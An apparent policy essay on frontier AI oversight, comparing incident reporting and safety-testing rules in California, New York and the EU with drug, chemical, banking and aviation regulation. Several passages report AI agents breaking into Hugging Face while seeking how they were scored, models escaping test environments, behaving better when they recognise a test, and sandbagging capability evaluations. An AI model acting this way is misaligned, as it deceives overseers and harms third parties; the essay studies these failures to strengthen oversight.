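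The wording allows both views, so the next case could turn out differently. An attack that compromises part of a company's infrastructure might count as serious harm to property. That is much harder to argue if an agent gets into a database, reads it and leaves without breaking anything. The developer would then have to report only if it accepted the Commission's broader reading or had signed the Code, which sets a separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code, but Meta has refused to.

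Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems." A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies.

Unlike California, Europe has an agency that can demand more information when a report is thin. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. By November, the Commission was asking both OpenAI and Anthropic how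 many incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If those reports are right, developers will detect a smaller share of incidents as the models become more capable.

The AI Office still relies on what the companies tell it. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations and urge the EU to build the capacity to check them.

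### After a report arrives

If the break-in had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI could have met its legal duty to report it in a few sentences. SB 53 requires the reporting form to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't require the form to cover causes or remedies. The state would have learned far less from such a report than the public did from METR's investigation.

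The EU asks for more. Article 55 covers "possible corrective measures" as well as the incident, and the Code asks signatories for the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related patterns the developer has noticed, such as data on near misses.

Sorting the reports is difficult too. California's Office of Emergency Services has long experience with wildfires and earthquakes but very little with AI. It must review every critical incident report from a developer but may choose whether to review reports from the public. Ziosi finds that California still has to decide how to triage incident information and needs to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. New York has assigned the work to a new office inside its financial regulator, and large AI developers will pay the office's costs.

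Very little of this will become public. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, other agencies or the federal government, but it must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These assessments were originally going to be public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill's late amendments.

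From 2027, the office will instead publish a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information. This format suits common events such as car accidents, where the totals are informative and nobody can identify individual drivers. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the yearly total of incidents may be zero or one. Readers can learn almost nothing about causes from such a total, and if the office adds enough detail to make the summary useful, they will probably recognise the company.

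California may not receive incident reports in future. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if that rule doesn't require developers to send reports to the state. New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send the state copies.

### Why counts mislead

As reports accumulate, lawmakers will be tempted to treat the yearly number as a measure of danger. But that number depends on four things:

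reports = use × hazard rate × share detected × share reported

The hazard rate is the number of incidents per unit of the technology's use. The regulator sees only a product that includes both use and the hazard rate, not the separate factors. In a hypothetical example, AI agents perform one billion tasks in the first year and cause ten incidents per million tasks. The next year, use doubles and the agents become much safer, while developers improve their monitoring and become more willing to report incidents.

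| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Incidents per million tasks | 10 | 4 |
| Incidents | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Share detected | 20% | 25% |
| Share of detected incidents reported | 10% | 20% |
| Reports | 200 | 400 |

The number of reports doubles, although the hazard rate has fallen by 60% and the total number of incidents by 20%. Newspapers would probably describe the increase in reports as a surge in AI accidents.

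The opposite mistake, reading a fall in reports as a fall in risk, is more dangerous. Suppose that use and detection stay at their first-year levels and the hazard rate doubles, but a lawsuit frightens developers into reporting only 2.5% of the incidents they detect. Reports would halve to 100 even though incidents had doubled to 20,000.

To tell these cases apart, a regulator needs separate information about the other factors. Developers can supply figures on use, since they already bill customers for it. The regulator can estimate the share of incidents detected by staging harmless ones inside a company and counting how many the company's monitors catch. It can estimate the share reported by comparing incident lists from two sources, such as developers and the public. If developers report 40 incidents, the public reports 30, and 10 appear on both lists, developers have reported a third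 of the incidents on the public's list. If they also reported a third of all incidents, there were about 120. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. It works only if the lists are independent, and they usually aren't, because a spectacular incident is likely to appear on both. That makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

None of the three states requires its agency to collect these figures. The yearly summaries will therefore be a poor guide to whether frontier AI is getting safer, even if every developer obeys the law.

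### Missing reports in medicine

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete reports for decades. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of side effects reported to regulators with the number that occurred. The median rate of under-reporting was 94%, so regulators typically learned of about one case in 17. In general practice, doctors reported serious reactions more often than minor ones, but hospital studies found that serious reactions went unreported about as often as the rest.

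Later work suggests that there is no single reporting rate. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) for anaphylaxis and for Guillain-Barré syndrome* (Miller and colleagues, 2020) estimated the share of cases of two serious conditions that reached the main American database of vaccine side effects. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the share ranged from 13% to 76% depending on the vaccine. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, it ranged from 12% to 64%. These figures are well above Hazell and Shakir's median, but they vary so widely that a regulator can't correct every count by multiplying it by the same number.

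Drug regulators partly correct for underreporting by comparing proportions. Suppose 5% of reports about one drug mention liver failure, but only 1% of reports about all other drugs do. This fivefold difference is a warning sign even if doctors report few side effects overall, as long as they aren't especially likely to report liver failure when they see it with that drug. This condition can fail after news coverage, because doctors report more of what they have just read about.

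An AI regulator could use the same method to check, for example, whether escapes from test environments make up an unusual share of one developer's reports. But it would need many reports of lesser failures for comparison, and the American definitions exclude those. Most of the doctors in these studies had no motive to hide anything, but were busy or unsure that the drug was to blame. Engineers at an AI company could fail to report for the same reasons, and their employer also has a motive to hide failures, which is to protect its reputation.

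### Too many reports in banking

Heavier fines for failing to report can make reports less useful, as Takáts (2007) explains in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* using the example of money laundering. Banks watch their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, which uses the reports to decide whom to investigate. A bank faces a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but an unnecessary report costs it little. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions it finds less and less suspicious. At the extreme, it reports everything, and the government knows no more about which transactions to investigate than if the bank had reported nothing.

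In a hypothetical case, a bank reports 90% of criminal transactions and 1% of honest ones, so a criminal transaction is 90 times as likely to be reported as an honest one. If fear of fines leads the bank to report all criminal transactions but also half of the honest ones, a criminal transaction is only twice as likely to be reported as an honest one.

Takáts finds the American record consistent with the model and suggests smaller fines and a fee for each report. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found in a 2018 survey that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of its members' reports. That figure probably understates how many reports are useful, because the industry has an interest in making the system look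 wasteful and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank.

Defensive filing isn't yet a danger for frontier AI in the United States. SB 53's reporting triggers are narrow, and shortly before passage the legislature cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is only 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company that barely meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold. But if California both lowers the reporting threshold to include near misses and raises the fines, the state could go from receiving too few reports to receiving too many. It would do better to lower the reporting threshold and reserve fines for companies that conceal incidents.

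### Immunity and the California lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, which the state's reporting law hadn't covered. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot."

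OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders investigate, and the state can now use the public record in court. Whatever the merits of the case, other developers will notice this, and one in the same position next year might disclose less. But lawsuits also produce information, because American courts can compel a company to hand over internal documents that no reporting law covers. And if disclosure always protected a company from being sued, victims would have no remedy and careless developers could avoid liability just by disclosing.

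As a compromise, aviation protects reports of near misses and leaves accidents to investigators and the courts. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport after its crew misunderstood their permitted altitude, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the next year because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences.

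NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Its analysts may call the reporter to clarify what happened. They then remove names and other identifying details, send alerts about urgent hazards and put selected accounts in a public database. The FAA promises not to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence as long as four conditions hold:

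- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no accident or crime.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives around 100,000 reports in a typical recent year, so people in aviation evidently trust it. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to determine, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. The system is useful because people explain in their reports how things went wrong, and one good report can be enough to get a confusing chart redrawn.

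This model would not have protected OpenAI from the lawsuit, because its immunity does not cover accidents and the break-in had a victim. It could apply to the many smaller events that precede an accident, such as an agent finding a way out of its test environment but not using it. Confidentiality would be harder to arrange than in aviation, where any of hundreds of thousands of people could have filed a given report. In AI, the technical details alone might identify the developer. The EU offers a much weaker assurance. Under the Commission's reporting template, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

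### Employees as a second source

When a company doesn't report an incident, its staff may be the only people who know about it. California's law relies heavily on them because, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complained, the state has no systematic way to check compliance.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report and tell directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed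 to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

These protections are strong for the people they cover, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes an engineer on another team who discovers a danger. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The legislature also removed contractors from the bill. The protections use the same definition of catastrophic risk that excluded the Hugging Face break-in from reporting, so an employee who warned about a similar near miss would have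 to connect it to a possible disaster on a much larger scale.

Illinois has similar whistleblower protections. Davis Wright Tremaine says the state's anonymous reporting channel, with its monthly and quarterly updates, goes beyond California's approach, but California's SB 53 already requires such a channel. Illinois does let employees use its Attorney General's workplace rights hotline. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

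A dispute at OpenAI was partly about how an employee had communicated with another organization, METR. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open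 disagreement about safety.

The public record doesn't settle which account is right. A company has legitimate reasons to restrict sensitive information, particularly about security weaknesses, but it can also use those restrictions to get rid of critics. Safety researchers are the employees SB 53 is most likely to cover, but its new whistleblower chapter doesn't protect even them when they take a concern to an outside evaluator. METR isn't a permitted recipient under the act because it is neither a government authority nor part of the company.

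## Required evaluations

Incident reports describe events that have already happened, so learning about a danger earlier requires testing for it. Legislators then have to decide who does the testing, who pays, and what happens if nobody has the data. The United States and Europe answered these questions in opposite ways for chemicals.

### Proving a risk before asking about it

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden of justifying tests on the regulator. About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews, and manufacturers could keep selling them without new tests. To require tests, the EPA first had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. It also had to show that existing data were insufficient to judge the chemical and that testing was necessary.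 The agency often needed the data it was seeking in order to show a risk.

A federal appeals court eased this circular requirement slightly in 1988, when it ruled that the EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspecting a risk. But the EPA still had to issue a formal rule for each demand, which could take two to ten years. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals.

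Manufacturers of new chemicals had to notify the EPA 90 days before production and submit any test results they had, but they did not have to run any tests. The EPA estimated that only about 15% of the notices contained health or safety data. Not testing was commercially safer, because a company that tested its product had to report any serious hazard it found.

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. If the EPA needs data to review a new chemical or evaluate an existing one, it can now order tests without writing a rule or first finding the risk that the tests would look for. It must also reach a decision on each new chemical before the manufacturer can sell it. But the amendment left the agency short of staff. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that the EPA typically finished its reviews of new chemicals within the 90-day limit less than 10% of the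 time.

### No data, no market

The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, makes companies responsible for supplying safety data on chemicals. Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance per year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit the data, and larger quantities require more tests. The article that sets out this duty is titled "No data, no market." By the last deadline for existing substances, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000.

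The files were often poor. In 2015, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment screened the files for the highest-volume chemicals and found clear gaps in more than half. In 2018, the European Chemicals Agency examined 286 files in detail and asked for more safety information on 211 of them, or 74%. It had picked many of these because it suspected a problem, so the share among all files was probably lower. Companies had often inferred a chemical's effects from those of a similar one without showing that the two were similar enough.

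REACH still produced far more data than the American law did. Its weakness was that the agency gave a company its registration number after checking only that the file was complete. It checked the contents in detail later, for a small share of files, while the chemicals stayed on sale. Until 2019 the agency had to check only 5% of files, a target the EU then raised to 20%.

### Drug regulation as a source of information

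The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines trial data closely, which helps keep bad drugs off the market. In *The Role of the FDA in Innovation Policy* (2007), the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg argues that the agency also makes firms produce trustworthy information about what drugs do, which they would otherwise produce too little of. Trials are expensive, competitors with similar drugs can use the results for free, and a bad result hurts sales. Doctors also struggle to tell a careful trial from a slanted one, so a firm earns little extra by running a careful one. Making approval depend on good trials gives the firm a reason to pay for them. Congress sometimes adds a reward, such as six more months without generic competition for a company that tests its drug in children at the FDA's request.

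The record from before 1962 supports Eisenberg's view. Until then, companies had to show only that a new drug was safe. When Congress began to require evidence that drugs worked, the FDA reviewed those already on sale. By 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. Some of the ineffective products had been in use for decades without the market revealing that they didn't work.

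The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), describes how the FDA's power to refuse a drug shaped the science. Companies designed their trials to satisfy the agency's reviewers, and the reviewers' standards became those of the field. Strict testing can also benefit an industry. Carpenter has argued that approval creates confidence, since doctors are more willing to prescribe a new drug if they trust the process behind it.

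In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law requiring trials of drugs' effectiveness had cut the number of new drugs introduced each year by more than half, without making them noticeably more effective. Economists have argued about his estimate ever since, but they generally agree that the trials delay new drugs.

The FDA can produce good evidence because it has the power to say in advance what counts as evidence, reanalyse a company's data and refuse approval. American states have given their AI regulators very little of this power.

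### What AI developers must test and publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must cover. They include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses third parties to assess risks, and how it secures unreleased model weights. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each subject, but the act doesn't name a test, a method or a passing score.

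Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report contains mostly basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments they made under their frameworks, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

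New York requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." The December 2025 version included a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's, which doesn't require an audit. New York's law may still end up more demanding, because the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. California's Office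 of Emergency Services can't write rules about how developers test.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art." The Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the AI Office a detailed report on each model, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These examples let officials see what the model was asked and how it answered, which a summary score would not show.

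| | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The developer | The developer, for four required risks |
| Minimum effort | None stated | At least the state of the art |
| Outside evaluators | Developer discloses how far it used them | Required, with exceptions |
| Public information | Framework, with summaries of assessments and results | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
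| Test details for the regulator | None required at release | Full report on each model |

The AI Office can also evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so. In the American states, the main check on a company depends on someone outside it comparing its reports with its promises.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to give the federal government the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

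### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made such a comparison and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Its complaint concerned OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. The framework covers the same four risks as the EU's Code and defines three severity tiers for each except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. For loss of control, a Tier 2 model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by people who monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

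Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without assigning a tier to any of them. Their system cards, which describe each model's safety tests, used OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the framework's highest level, for cyberattacks. The older framework has no category for loss of control, although OpenAI had disclosed weeks earlier that its models had broken out of a test environment.

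OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with the law.

The framework's wording gives OpenAI some discretion, since OpenAI promises tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But OpenAI also says in the framework that it reviews the tiers for each risk when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result. Otherwise, it may have broken its own framework, which is a separate violation. OpenAI could reply that the system card already amounts to a summary. In it, OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to take misaligned and potentially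 destructive actions. That comparison is useful, but readers can't tell from it which tier Astra belongs in.

An earlier complaint from the same group, in February 2026, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model didn't. This dispute also concerned the framework's wording, which the company admitted was ambiguous. California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue under SB 53, declined to comment.

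Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are." A company can therefore break the law by skipping a specific test it promised, but could hardly break it if it had promised only a "holistic" review. Enforcing these promises strictly without setting a minimum will encourage vaguer frameworks, but if the state doesn't enforce them at all, the frameworks are worth no more than the earlier voluntary ones.

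### Independent assessors

Bommasani and colleagues warned California that transparency was not enough and that someone independent had to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation used this warning against SB 53. Legislators dropped yearly audits from the bill. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

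California returned to the subject with SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" and procedures for suspending them. An applicant must show that it has qualified staff, explain its methods, and remain free from the control of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay it at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

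No developer has to hire an auditor. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. An early version gave developers a strong incentive to have their models certified. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case. The change is better for victims, but it gives developers less reason to pay for an assessment.

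A companion law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from checking compliance with state law after that date. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because California would be creating its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. Developers in Illinois, where compulsory audits start in 2028, will have to choose auditors a year before California's registry is due.

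It is unclear who will do all this work. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argued in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that no American agency was equipped to audit AI and that the independence of private auditors is notoriously hard to secure. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly objects that the most important requirements in a set of federal proposals from OpenAI depend on test methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet and would take years to develop. Ziosi agrees that California has to strengthen its supply of evaluators. The field is also small. One contributor to that Carnegie report has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California office that receives the incident reports.

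SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result won't make assessors independent if the client can choose a more lenient one next year. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. California could copy most of this scheme by assigning assessors itself and charging developers a common fee.

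### What a test result shows

Even an honest assessor can learn only a limited amount from a test. If a model writes a working attack on a well-defended system, and the tester rules out cheating, then the model has that ability. The tester has to check for cheating because, as METR found, the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been looking for how OpenAI scored them.

Failing a capability test doesn't show that a model lacks the capability. The model may have needed a better prompt, more attempts or a tool that the testers didn't provide. It may also have refused because of safety training that a determined user could undo. OpenAI's framework therefore treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

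Tests of an easier step, by contrast, can help rule out a danger. Someone who can't culture bacteria can't make a biological weapon from them, but many people who can culture bacteria couldn't make a weapon either. If a model truly lacks a necessary skill, testers can rule out the larger danger, while a pass means only that they should look further. OpenAI uses some of its evaluations this way. The method requires few resources, but it works only if the model really lacks the skill and an attacker can't skip the step or get help with it.

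The number of trials also matters. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of cases. Testers who try 300 times have about a 5% chance of never seeing it, because 0.99<sup>300</sup> is roughly 0.05. So 300 clean trials can rule out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, a million uses by customers would produce about 10,000 dangerous events. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, testers would need about three million clean trials. These calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

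### Models that recognise tests

That assumption has become harder to defend. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models that are now more than a year old to tell the two apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human volunteers.

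Recognising a test is a problem if it changes how a model behaves, and Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives evidence that it can. In about 13% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on believing it was being tested.

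An AI model may learn in training to behave differently when it is being tested, even if no one intends it to. Carmakers have caused the same problem on purpose. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and the EU later added road tests to its approval process.

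A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute had one team train five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions, and asked another team to identify those models, which it couldn't do reliably. Questioning the models failed because the deceptive ones imitated weaker models well. A short round of extra training on correct answers restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Because the deceptive models were trained to sandbag, the experiment doesn't show how often models do so on their own.

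### Effort, choice and age

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their agent solved 29% of a set of hacking puzzles designed for high-school students. By December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev et al.) reported a score of 95% using simple methods, such as asking the model to plan first and allowing several attempts. Part of the gain came from newer models rather than greater effort. In 2025, Petrov and Volkov offered $7,500 in prizes to outsiders who entered AI agents in two hacking contests (*Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation*). The best entries finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one contest and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other. A safety report that doesn't describe the prompts, tools and budget behind a score is therefore very hard to interpret. *Open Problems in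 Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so they never test for some dangers.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4. A company that wants to publish its highest score on a ranking would want to publish its lowest on a test of dangerous abilities. If each version of a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time, a developer that tries seven independent versions has a 52% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. SB 53 partly protects against this by requiring large developers to summarise every assessment of catastrophic risk they make under their frameworks. But developers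 write these frameworks themselves, and a trial run may not count as an assessment.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the software tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled in length about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. Length here means the time a task takes a skilled person. If the hardest task in a test takes a person eight hours and the best models can manage one hour, then after three doublings, or 21 months, the test no longer distinguishes a strong model from a much stronger one. If doubling takes four months, this happens in a year. A reassuring result can go out of date even faster, because users give an old model new tools. Under the EU's Code, signatories must update the report on each of their most capable models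 at least every six months. California requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model, and each developer defines "substantially" in its own framework.

### Better tests

Regulators can deal with weak testing by requiring a minimum level of effort. The EU's Code asks signatories to draw out a model's abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and to guard against models that hide what they can do. OpenAI went further in August 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone could download. Its researchers trained a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and found that it still performed below the company's o3 model. A clean result after such effort is much stronger evidence than one from ordinary prompting. A rule could also require developers to publish scores at several levels of effort. If the score is still rising at the highest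 level, nobody should treat it as the limit of the model's abilities.

More thorough testing takes money and computing power, so it makes sense to require the most from developers whose models are close to a dangerous threshold, where a better test is most likely to change a decision.

Giving outside evaluators access would help with selective reporting if they get more than the public product. They need versions without the usual refusals, the model's written reasoning and enough time. SB 53 at least doesn't count giving a model to an outside evaluator as deploying it. Developers worry about leaks of trade secrets and dangerous findings, and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests sharing different information with different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how a developer trains its models. Test results and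 information on safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own, which would give developers a reason to take part. The proposal also requires a government recipient that can keep secrets, understand the material, act on it and remain impartial, which few agencies can do now.

Drug law has another defence against selective reporting. Since 2007, American law has required sponsors to register most drug trials in a public database around the time they begin, so anyone can notice if the results never appear. AI developers could register their planned safety tests confidentially with a regulator, along with the result that would count as dangerous. They could still add tests later, but the regulator would be able to see if they dropped one.

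Common protocols would make the results comparable. Toxicology got them after investigators found in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest American testing companies, had fabricated data on drugs and pesticides. The FDA responded in 1978 with rules on good laboratory practice, which require laboratories to keep enough records for an inspector to reconstruct a study. The rules make fraud much easier to catch, but they don't require a particular finding or even a sensible design.

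Regulators would do better to standardise the record of an AI test than its questions. The record would include the exact version of the model, the tools, the number of attempts and the failures. Evaluators would keep the questions secret and replace them often, because developers could train models on the answers to a fixed public set, deliberately or by accident. Article 55's requirement for "standardised protocols" gives the EU a legal basis for this. Until such protocols exist, two companies can both report that a model is below a dangerous threshold and mean quite different things.

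## Staged deployment

Some harms appear only once people use a model, and staged deployment is a way to find them by releasing the model to a limited group first. Each stage needs a measurement, a rule for moving on written in advance, and the power to go back if the results are bad. A stage with no measurement only delays wider release, and a company under commercial pressure can nearly always find a reason to continue if it has no rule for moving on.

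In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without trying it on a small group first, and crashed about 8.5 million of them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company now releases such updates in stages.

### Drug trials

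Medicines law has the most developed system of stages. Before anyone in the United States takes an experimental drug, its developer must send the FDA the results of laboratory and animal studies and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. Human trials then usually go through three phases. The participant numbers below are the FDA's typical figures.

| Phase | People | Main purpose | Rarest side effect likely to appear |
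|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Find a safe dose | 1 in 7 to 1 in 33 |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | See whether the drug seems to work, and find common side effects | 1 in 100, with 300 patients |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | Compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| After approval | Thousands to millions | Find rare and delayed side effects | Rarer than 1 in 1,000, if someone notices and reports it |

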